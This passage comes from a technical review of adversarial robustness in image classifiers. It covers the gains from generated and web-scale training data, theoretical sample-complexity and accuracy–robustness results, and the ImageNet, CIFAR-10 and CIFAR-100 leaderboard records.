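The results for the larger WRN-70-16 support this. It reached 65.54% with 1 million images and 400 epochs, 2.2 points above the smaller network. It reached 67.92% with 5 million images and 800 epochs, and 70.69% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. The last result is 3.4 points above the smaller network's best.

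### Is data the main driver?

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 70.69%, a gain of 16.3 points. The first million extra images added 9.0 points without increasing training compute. Using more images and training the small network for longer added another 4.0, and switching to a larger network added the last 3.4. By this breakdown, extra data contributed the most.

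The nine-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of the added images, because the starting recipe was not the best available without them. Rebuffi and colleagues got 57.50% from a WRN-28-10 by using CutMix. Against that baseline, the first million images would add about six points. CutMix and generated images seem to serve the same purpose. When Wang and colleagues added CutMix to their million generated images, robust accuracy fell slightly, to 62.81%, and none of the four other augmentations they tried beat plain cropping and flipping.

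Attributing the last 7.4 points to computation and model size understates the role of data. Extra data seems better described as what allows more computation and larger models to help. The best evidence is that the same extra epochs hurt in the top row of the table, without generated images, and help in the lower rows. Still more data would not necessarily raise the record. On the WRN-28-10, the benefit of new images had run out by about 20 million, and a network that could use hundreds of millions has to be much larger and train for much longer.

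### Training without real pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues report 71.7% robust accuracy for a network trained only on generated pictures, two points below their record and above every result from before 2024. This gap is only a rough measure of what real pictures add unless the two networks match in size and training length. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 0.2 points when they removed the real pictures from its training mix. At a smaller scale, Wang and colleagues found that training on 1 million generated pictures alone produced a more robust classifier than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

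The results show that a good generator passes on nearly everything a robust classifier can use from real images, in a form that is harder to memorise. They don't show that robustness is possible without real images, because all of these generators learned from them.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses Wang and colleagues' training recipe and their sets of 1, 20 and 50 million generated images, but also trains the classifier to align its internal features with those of the diffusion model that made the images. It reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If these improvements hold up under independent attacks, the generator contains useful information that its images alone do not convey, and the next gains could come from using generators differently rather than generating more images.

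### What "no extra data" leaves out

For the CIFAR-10 networks of Wang and colleagues, RobustBench's "no extra data" label is literally true, since both the generator and the classifier that filtered its output learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. (FID compares pictures by means of a network trained on ImageNet, so choosing generator settings by FID lets in a trace of outside information, but hardly enough to matter.)

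The data column doesn't show how much computation these entries used. Generating 5 million images took about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs, so 50 million would take four or five days. Training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs then took about two weeks on eight A100s. A network trained for 200 epochs on the original 50,000 images isn't comparable, although it has the same mark in the data column.

Labelling generated pictures as "no extra data" would be seriously misleading if the generator had learned from outside pictures. Experiments on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes taken from ImageNet, show how much outside pictures can help. A WRN-28-10 trained on it without generated pictures had a robust accuracy of 21.56%. Wang and colleagues added 1 million pictures from an EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone and reached 23.40%. With the same number of pictures from an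 EDM trained on the whole of ImageNet, they reached 31.30%. The gain was about five times as large, and most of it came from photographs that the classifier never saw.

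## Theory of why robust classifiers need more data

Extra training images raise robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy. Theorists have found settings where this has to happen, because learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. Progress in these settings is slow but has no fixed limit. Other theorists have described settings where no classifier can be both accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. If photographs were like this second kind of setting, robust accuracy would have a ceiling below 100%.

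### Learning from one example

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a very simple problem. Each example is a list of d numbers from class y = +1 or y = −1:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is a list of class means that the learner doesn't know, g is bell-curve noise, independent in each position, and σ sets the amount of noise. The means are about 1 in size, and σ is at most a constant times the fourth root of d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one labelled example is then enough for 99% accuracy on unaltered examples. For 99% accuracy when an attacker may shift every value by up to ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough. (This holds for ε up to 1/4. For very small ε, one example is still enough.)

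CIFAR pictures have d = 3,072, so √d is about 55. Suppose every mean is +1 or −1 and σ is 4.8. The learner keeps its one example, from class +1, as a template. To classify a new example, it multiplies each value by the matching template value, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the sum. Each template value is mostly noise and has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the sum combines the evidence from all 3,072 values. For new examples of class +1, the sum averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,300, so it is positive about 99% of the time.

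An attacker lowers the sum by shifting each value against the sign of the matching template value. The damage is ε times the sum of the template's absolute values, so noise in the template adds to the damage instead of cancelling out. The template values average 3.9 in absolute value, so with ε = 1/4 the attacker can remove 3,072 × 3.9 × 1/4, or about 3,000. This is nearly all of the sum's average value, and robust accuracy is about 52%. If the learner averages five examples into one template, much of the noise cancels. The template values then average 1.9 in absolute value, the attacker can remove only about 1,460, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

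At CIFAR's dimension, this problem takes five examples instead of one, close to the 3.5 that ε²√d gives. Schmidt and colleagues' explicit guarantee, 64ε²√d, gives 222, but it is a loose upper bound that they proved for much less noise. These numbers don't predict how many examples CIFAR itself needs, because ε here is relative to the class means and doesn't correspond to 8/255.

They also proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every method is close to guessing. When the noise is large, the best estimate of θ after a few examples is near zero in every position. If it is within ε of zero everywhere, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. Given what the learner has seen, both classes then have the same distribution, so the learner gets about half the examples wrong. At d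 = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, this lower bound is too weak to rule out learning from one example, but it shows that the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples when each example has a hundred times as many values.

### When robustness needs little extra data

The gap depends heavily on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second problem, every value is +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy as well as standard accuracy. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are almost black and white, and adding a rounding layer let networks become robust on them with far fewer examples, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

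A recent theorem seems to contradict the Gaussian result, but the two are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst case over all data distributions. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness raises the number of examples needed in that worst case by at most a constant factor. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026), also a worst-case result, similarly improves on the best earlier guarantee, which grew exponentially with the richness of the set of rules the learner may choose from. In the worst case, learning a linear rule takes on the order of d examples even without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues' problem is unusually easy without an attacker, so robust learning can take √d times as many examples there and still need fewer than the worst case. The gap is largest where ordinary learning is easy,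 which may well be the case for CIFAR-10, since ordinary classifiers do so well on it.

The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues argue this theoretically in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), using the same split of robust error as Uesato and colleagues. However, Chen, Min and colleagues proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) that in two simple data models, more data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

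### A robust rule that takes exponentially many examples

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a far more extreme case. Each example has d features. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and a hidden rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

An ordinary classifier can label every example correctly from the sign of the last feature. A robust classifier can't use that feature, because the attacker can set it to zero. It has to learn the hidden rule instead, and because the rule follows no pattern, it has to learn each combination of large features separately. A perfectly robust classifier does exist, and it applies the hidden rule to the large features.

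With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, 23 features are enough to make every learning method fail. The 22 large features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51% over the possible rules. Each additional feature doubles the number of examples needed.

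The theorem proves only that such a problem can exist, and photographs are not this arbitrary, so Prach and Lampert looked for signs of it in CIFAR-10. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does, which makes robustness easy to certify. They limited the total Euclidean length of the change to the input to 36/255, about a twelfth of the length when every value changes by 8/255, so their results aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

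Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. Adding computation without more data gave diminishing gains. The networks could fit the training images robustly, so their capacity was not the main obstacle at this amount of data. The trend continued with generated images, but gains eventually shrank if the network stayed the same size. The best network of this kind that they cite reached 78.1% with a million generated images.

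They also tested whether CIFAR-10 has small but informative features like the one in their theorem. Principal component analysis rewrites each picture as a sum of 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. They kept some of these patterns, removed the others and trained both kinds of network on the result.

| Components kept | Share of variation | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
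|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network can classify 85% of pictures correctly from 2% of the variation, while a robust network can make almost no use of it. CIFAR-10 therefore contains features that are informative but too small to survive an attack. These features explain only part of the difficulty, because the ordinary network still gets 91% right with components 513 and above removed, which is 30 points higher than the robust network's certified accuracy.

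Prach and Lampert proved that if a robust classifier exists, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, will also become robust with enough data. They estimated from the distances between CIFAR-10 images that the data behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. Even with so few dimensions, putting a training image within a Euclidean distance of about 1 from a new image would take at least 10³¹ training images, far more than anyone could collect. A network that generalises better than nearest-neighbour matching would need far fewer.

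### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A robust network's output should change slowly as the picture changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures the fastest change anywhere, so a small constant means a smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples of dimension d satisfies, up to logarithmic and noise-dependent factors,

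$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about n parameters can fit n examples in d dimensions, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data. Any one smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match random labels at n points, with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²), where L is its Lipschitz constant. The learner needs a very large collection of functions to have a good chance that one of them matches, and the size of the collection grows exponentially with p. The theorem also requires weights of limited size and some noise in the labels, and it holds only for functions whose training error is below the noise level. *Four Extensions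 of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes some conditions, for example by covering functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

Whether the law explains why a WRN-70-16 is more robust than a WRN-28-10 depends on how d is measured. If d is the 3,072 values in each image, nd is 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and only the larger network has more weights than that. But images vary in far fewer independent ways. With Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 dimensions, nd is only 1.4 million, which both networks easily exceed, so the law would not explain the difference. Bubeck and Sellke make the same kind of adjustment and call the comparison with real data highly speculative. For MNIST, they predict that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters, while Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust with somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million.

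For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, which would mean that earlier networks were too small. Their estimate uses 14 million images, about eleven times as many as the standard training set. Correcting for that lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

The law also measures smoothness by Euclidean distance and concerns the fit to training data, whereas the leaderboard measures L-infinity robustness on new images. It may not apply to the record networks at all, because a network trained for only a few passes over tens of millions of generated images probably doesn't fit them below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the requirement in the same way. The law gives a plausible reason why size helps, but it sets no maximum for robust accuracy, since a larger network can always satisfy it.

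### Can accuracy and robustness conflict?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem where more data and larger networks don't help. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label, averaging +η in one class and −η in the other, with much more noise than signal. Together these weak features identify the class more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier relies on them. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can shift the weak features' averages from +η to −η, so that together they indicate the wrong class.

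The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy mislabels at most a fifth of those, so in at least four fifths it follows the faint features over the strong one. The attacker reverses the faint features in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. These then look exactly like examples of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier mislabels at least four fifths of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and no classifier can have higher robust accuracy.

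This ceiling remains even with unlimited data. It applies to photographs only if an attacker can make pictures of different classes look alike within the perturbation budget.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between images of different classes, which is the largest difference between any two corresponding pixel values. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, or 54 of 255 levels. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. An attacker who could change both images in a pair by 8 levels would close only 16 levels of the gap.

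Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever all pictures of different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. The classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. An attacked picture is within one budget of its original and more than one budget from every picture of another class. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in image classification, and that Tsipras and colleagues' example doesn't resemble real pictures, because its classes overlap.

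The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two pictures count as 54 levels apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, and nearly any two photographs differ by more than that in at least one value. The measurement also covers only the pictures in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer pairs may exist among all possible pictures, but argue that they must be rare. Their classifier also requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, so its existence is little evidence that anyone can train one.

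In their own experiments, the immediate problem was again overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation, raised a TRADES network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. Dropout didn't help a network trained with the 2017 loss.

### What would prove a ceiling

Optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another as efficiently as possible, can be used to calculate a ceiling on robust accuracy that holds for every classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from pairs of examples with different labels that an attacker can make identical. Any classifier must get at least one example in each pair wrong. Suppose there are 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and 10 separate cat-dog pairs lie within twice the attacker's perturbation budget of each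 other. The attacker can move both pictures in each pair to the point halfway between them, so every classifier makes at least 10 errors in 200, and robust accuracy can't exceed 95%. Optimal transport finds the pairing that gives the strongest bound.

Yang and colleagues report that the guaranteed error is zero on standard datasets at the usual budgets. This adds little to their distance measurements, because pictures from different classes can't be paired if no two are within twice the budget of each other. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives bounds from the geometry of whole distributions instead of samples. Such a bound could reveal a ceiling that can't be found from the dataset's pictures alone, but nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so any figure for CIFAR-10 would depend on a model of it.

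None of these results establishes a ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or predicts the irreducible loss that researchers obtain by fitting scaling laws. They also leave open another possible limit, because some attacked pictures may no longer show their original class to a person. A classifier that agreed with people would get those pictures wrong on the benchmark. This could happen however far apart the original photographs are, since an attacked picture doesn't have to match any picture in the dataset.

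## The ImageNet record and web-scale training

At a budget of 4/255, the best reported robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 38% in 2020 to 71% in 2024. The gains up to about 60% came from newer and larger networks and from better training on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. The last 11 points came from AdvXL, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who trained on generated CIFAR pictures.) AdvXL added more than a billion captioned pictures from the web, so it tests whether adversarial training keeps improving when real pictures are no longer scarce.

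### Early scores at other budgets

Adversarial training on ImageNet started before 2020, but the early scores don't belong in this series because those projects used budgets above 4/255, targeted attacks, or both. Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large experiments. Adversarial logit pairing then trained networks to give similar output scores to a picture and its attacked copy, and Xie and colleagues' feature denoising added filtering layers inside the network.

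A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong label. AutoAttack succeeds if the network gives any of the 999 wrong labels, so a network scores higher against a targeted attack of the same strength. A larger perturbation budget lowers the score a lot. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a network at a budget of 4/255 and attacked it at several budgets.

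| Budget of the attack | none | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

Raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers this network's score by 26 points, more than the total gain on ImageNet between 2020 and 2023. Retraining it briefly at 8/255 recovers only about three of those points. Nobody can convert the early scores to the current scale, because the two differences work in opposite directions and their size depends on the network.

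Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) that logit pairing can defeat the usual attack without making the network correspondingly more robust.

### From 38% to 60% without outside pictures

The series of comparable results begins with the ResNets trained by Salman and colleagues (2020). Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal then trained XCiT, a type of vision transformer, in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2023) trained a plain vision transformer (ViT) for 300 epochs. In the same year, Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned with ideas from transformers, and Liu, Dong and colleagues trained both ConvNeXt and a transformer called Swin.

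The scores below are AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255, as listed in Singh et al. and Wang, Li et al. The standard test uses 5,000 ImageNet validation images that RobustBench selected.

| Work | Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69 | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal | XCiT-L12 | 104 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
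| Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal | ViT-B | 87 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B, new stem | 89 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L, new stem | 198 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 197 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

The "new stem" changes the first layers. An ordinary ConvNeXt begins by cutting the image into separate 4 × 4 pixel squares, and a ViT begins with 16 × 16 squares. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a few small, overlapping convolutions that shrink the image gradually.

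They also measured how much each part of their training recipe contributes. Their smaller networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, have 22 to 29 million weights each. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random start, random crops only, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
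| pretrained start | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

A pretrained start means beginning adversarial training from the weights of an ordinary classifier. That classifier has no robustness, but it already recognises the pictures, which makes the first stage much easier. Starting this way adds 4.5 to 9.9 points. Singh and colleagues pretrained on the same ImageNet pictures, so the gain needs no new data. They saw no further benefit from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet.

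Starting from pretrained weights also makes heavy augmentation possible. Singh and colleagues combined CutMix and MixUp with random distortions and erased patches. A ConvNeXt failed to train on these images from random weights but gained about five points from pretrained ones. The ViTs gained almost nothing from augmentation in 50 epochs, then four to five points when trained for 300. The measured gain from each change therefore depends on the order of the rows, and longer training might have helped the ViTs less without the earlier augmentation.

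Together the training changes gained 11.5 to 13.7 points, but the starting recipe was weak. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal had already reached 44.4% with a ConvNeXt-T by combining light augmentation, strong weight decay and a perturbation budget that grew during the first epochs. The new recipe improved on that result by 4.2 points with the same network, and the new stem and a third attack step added another 1.6.

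Some settings that matter on CIFAR-10 made little difference on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues saw little or no benefit from weight averaging, and changing the weight decay around its default value had no effect. On CIFAR-10 both settings mainly limit overfitting, which is probably less severe on ImageNet, with 25 times as many training images. The number of attack steps also mattered little, since training with one step instead of two lowered a ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy only from 47.5% to 46.4%. One-step training had failed on CIFAR-10 in 2017, but the allowed perturbation there was twice as large.

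Larger models were more robust, but the gains shrank as size increased. With the new stem and 50 epochs of training, robust accuracy was 47.5% for a model with 29 million weights, 52.4% for one with 50 million and 54.4% for one with 89 million.

The size of the test image affects the score. Singh and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt-B on 224 × 224 images, but it scored 57.3% when tested at 256 × 256 and 56.1% at 224 × 224. This is surprising, because a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. At 4/255 the larger image helps the network more than the attacker, while at 8/255 and high resolution it helps the attacker more. The larger ConvNeXt-L rises from 57.7% to 59.4% when tested at 320 × 320. That nearly matches the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues, whose adversarial training took about three times as much computation, so the ranking at the top of this table depends partly on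 the test resolution.

### Does MeanSparse's 62.12% hold?

Bunzel's comparison of the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench ranks a Swin-L with the MeanSparse filtering step first, at 62.12%, 2.5 points above the plain Swin-L's 59.6%. But 62.12% is an AutoAttack score, and on CIFAR AutoAttack overstated the robustness of MeanSparse networks by 2.2 to 3.1 points. The same correction would put the ImageNet network between 59.0% and 59.9%, about level with the plain Swin-L. The claimed gain is therefore doubtful, and 59.6% is the safer record for training on ImageNet alone.

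Testing on different images can produce an apparent gain just as large. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) confirmed an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.3% for the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues on 1,000 random validation images. The same network scores 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000 images. With 1,000 images the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so much of the difference could be chance.

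### How AdvXL trains on web pictures

Liu and colleagues trained their Swin-L for 300 passes over ImageNet, with three attack steps per image. Training this way on billions of images would take a huge amount of compute, so Wang, Li and colleagues split training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short, more thorough one.

In the first stage, the network trains on pictures shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, each attacked with a single PGD step. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts a full-size picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches but a shrunk one into only 7 × 7 = 49, so each pass through the network takes about a quarter of the computation. In the short stage that follows, the network trains on full-size pictures with three attack steps.

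These savings lowered the robust accuracy of a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet. Against a 20-step PGD attack, the model scored 54.5% when trained on full-size images throughout and 52.5% when the first stage used shrunken images. Other ways to reach 49 patches did worse. Dropping three quarters of the patches at random gave 46.5%, and keeping one solid block gave 49.3%. Shrinking presumably works better because it loses detail but keeps the whole object in view.

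Most of the protection against strong attacks comes from the short stage. Without it, the network trained on downsized images scored 39.3%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the long stage doubled the computation and left the score at 52.5%. Using one step in the short stage lowered it to 50.6%. The network can evidently learn what objects look like while training against weak attacks and acquire much of its resistance later.

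Web pictures also lack class labels. They come with captions, so Wang, Li and colleagues borrowed the method of CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with text. A text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, v, and the network in training turns each picture into a list of the same length, u. For a batch of n pictures with their captions, the loss is:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

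The product of u and v is large when a picture and a caption match. The left fraction is the probability of choosing the correct caption for picture i from all the captions in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability of choosing the correct picture for caption i. The network also learns τ, which controls how sharply these probabilities favour the best match. The attacker alters the pictures to raise L, and the trainer adjusts the picture network to lower it. The text encoder was trained in earlier work and stays fixed. It can also turn class names into lists of numbers that serve as a classifier's weights.

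Captions identify a picture's class less precisely than labels do, but they can describe things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The size of the text encoder hardly mattered, as three sizes gave results between 62.2% and 62.3%.

### What more pictures added

Wang, Li and colleagues then increased the network size, dataset size and length of training. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. The scores are robust accuracies under the 20-step PGD attack, and compute is relative to that used to train the ViT-L on ImageNet alone.

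| Network | Added dataset | Pictures processed in the long stage | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 0.3 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 1 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 2 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 4.8 | 60.5% |
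| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 5.2 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 23 | 68.2% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two ViT-L networks that each processed 256 million pictures, counting repeats. One trained on each ImageNet picture about 200 times. The other trained on ten times as many different pictures, with no extra computation, and scored 1.4 points higher. Tripling the length of training on the larger dataset added another 2.2 points. On ImageNet alone, Wang, Li and colleagues had found diminishing gains from longer training.

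How much a larger network helps also depends on the data. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points with ImageNet alone and 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Experiments with generated CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern, but the ImageNet-21K images are real, so the effect is not specific to generated data.

The jump to 68.2% is harder to interpret. Between the last two ViT-H networks in the table, the dataset grew a hundredfold, the number of images processed rose more than sixfold, and captions replaced labels. Robust accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

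More data also changed which design worked best. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B beat a ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M added, a ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. Rankings on ImageNet alone are therefore a poor guide to which network will do best at web scale.

For their record, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a ViT-g with about one billion weights, roughly five times as many as the Swin-L, on DataComp-1B. They shrank the pictures in the long stage further, to 84 × 84, to save computation, and added a last stage at 336 × 336. The ViT-g scored 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered pictures. A ViT-H trained in the same three stages scored 69.8% under AutoAttack. Before the 336-pixel stage, it had reached only 68.2% under the usually weaker PGD attack, so the higher resolution seems to account for at least a point or two of the record.

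The ViT-g's robust accuracy is 11.4 points higher than the Swin-L's. Its clean accuracy is 5.0 points higher, and the share of images it classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one is 12.9%, compared with 19.3% for the Swin-L. So a little under half of the gain comes from better general recognition, and the rest comes from better resistance to attacks.

The team estimates that training took about 12 times as much compute as the Swin-L, and that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. Within AdvXL, the ViT-g used 60% more compute than the ViT-H and gained 1.2 points of robust accuracy, with no gain in clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation when they enlarged everything together, but enlarging only the network produced much smaller gains.

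The gains also extend to kinds of attack that were not used in training. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ViT-g scores 70.4% against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change to 2, and 46.7% against attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes to 75. These scores are about 14 and 13 points above the best earlier networks trained against L-infinity attacks. Such even gains suggest that the network did not just learn to withstand one narrow kind of perturbation.

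### Outside tests and later work

Wang, Li and colleagues measured the 71.0% themselves, using the full AutoAttack and RobustBench's 5,000 images. Their network is not among the 30 in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, where the highest score is 62.12%. The leaderboard's maintainers have therefore not confirmed the ImageNet record, although they have confirmed the CIFAR-10 one.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacked the AdvXL networks in a different role, as the image encoder in LLaVA, a system in which a language model describes pictures and answers questions about them. On a standard captioning test, the larger AdvXL network scored 108.4 without an attack and 45.3 under the most damaging of three L-infinity attacks, keeping 42% of its score. An adversarially trained ViT-B fell from 77.3 to 11.3, keeping 15%. The AdvXL network is clearly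 more robust than the smaller ViT-B in this use, but caption scores can't confirm a classification accuracy of 71.0%.

A large drop under independent testing seems unlikely, because AdvXL uses ordinary PGD training and adds no component that would mask gradients. A drop of a few points is more plausible, because AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, and the precision of the arithmetic can also affect the result. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers are much stronger than the same attacks computed with 16-bit numbers, which people often use to save memory on large networks. An independent test of a billion-weight network should therefore use 32-bit numbers. Even a drop of five points would leave AdvXL well above the Swin-L.

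Later work on robust vision-language models has mostly pursued other goals. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adversarially trains CLIP networks on ImageNet pictures with captions that another model wrote. Training its larger network took about six days on four A100 GPUs, far less compute than AdvXL used. Its evaluation uses only two of AutoAttack's loss functions, so its scores would not be comparable with the record even at the same perturbation budget.

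No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have raised the ImageNet record above 71.0%. Reznik and colleagues chose high-performing robust ImageNet networks for their 2026 experiments, and the two strongest were still the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from 2023. Few teams can afford to train at AdvXL's scale, so the lack of a higher score is weak evidence that web-scale training has reached its limit.

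## Why CIFAR-100 and ImageNet scores stay below CIFAR-10

CIFAR-100 has the same image size, number of training images and attack budget as CIFAR-10, but its record robust accuracy is 31 points lower. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 leads the CIFAR-100 list, with 75.22% clean accuracy and a best known robust accuracy of 42.66% (42.67% under AutoAttack).

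The CIFAR-100 record rose in two large steps. A network that started from pretrained weights reached 28.42% in January 2019, and Adversarial Weight Perturbation added less than half a point in 2020. That October, Gowal and colleagues reached 36.88% with a larger network and real images from outside the dataset. Wang and colleagues set the next record in February 2023, and no later entry on the list has beaten it.

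### Comparing the datasets fairly

The record-holding models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a poor comparison because the CIFAR-10 model is larger and was trained on six times as many generated images. The table instead compares models from several teams that trained the same architecture in much the same way on both datasets. It gives each model's best known robust accuracy from RobustBench and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

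| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Ratio | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Ratio | Gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained start, WRN-28-10 (2019) | 87.11% | 54.92% | 0.63 | 59.23% | 28.42% | 0.48 | 26.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), no added pictures | 85.29% | 57.14% | 0.67 | 60.86% | 30.03% | 0.49 | 27.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), real added pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% | 0.72 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 0.53 | 29.0 |
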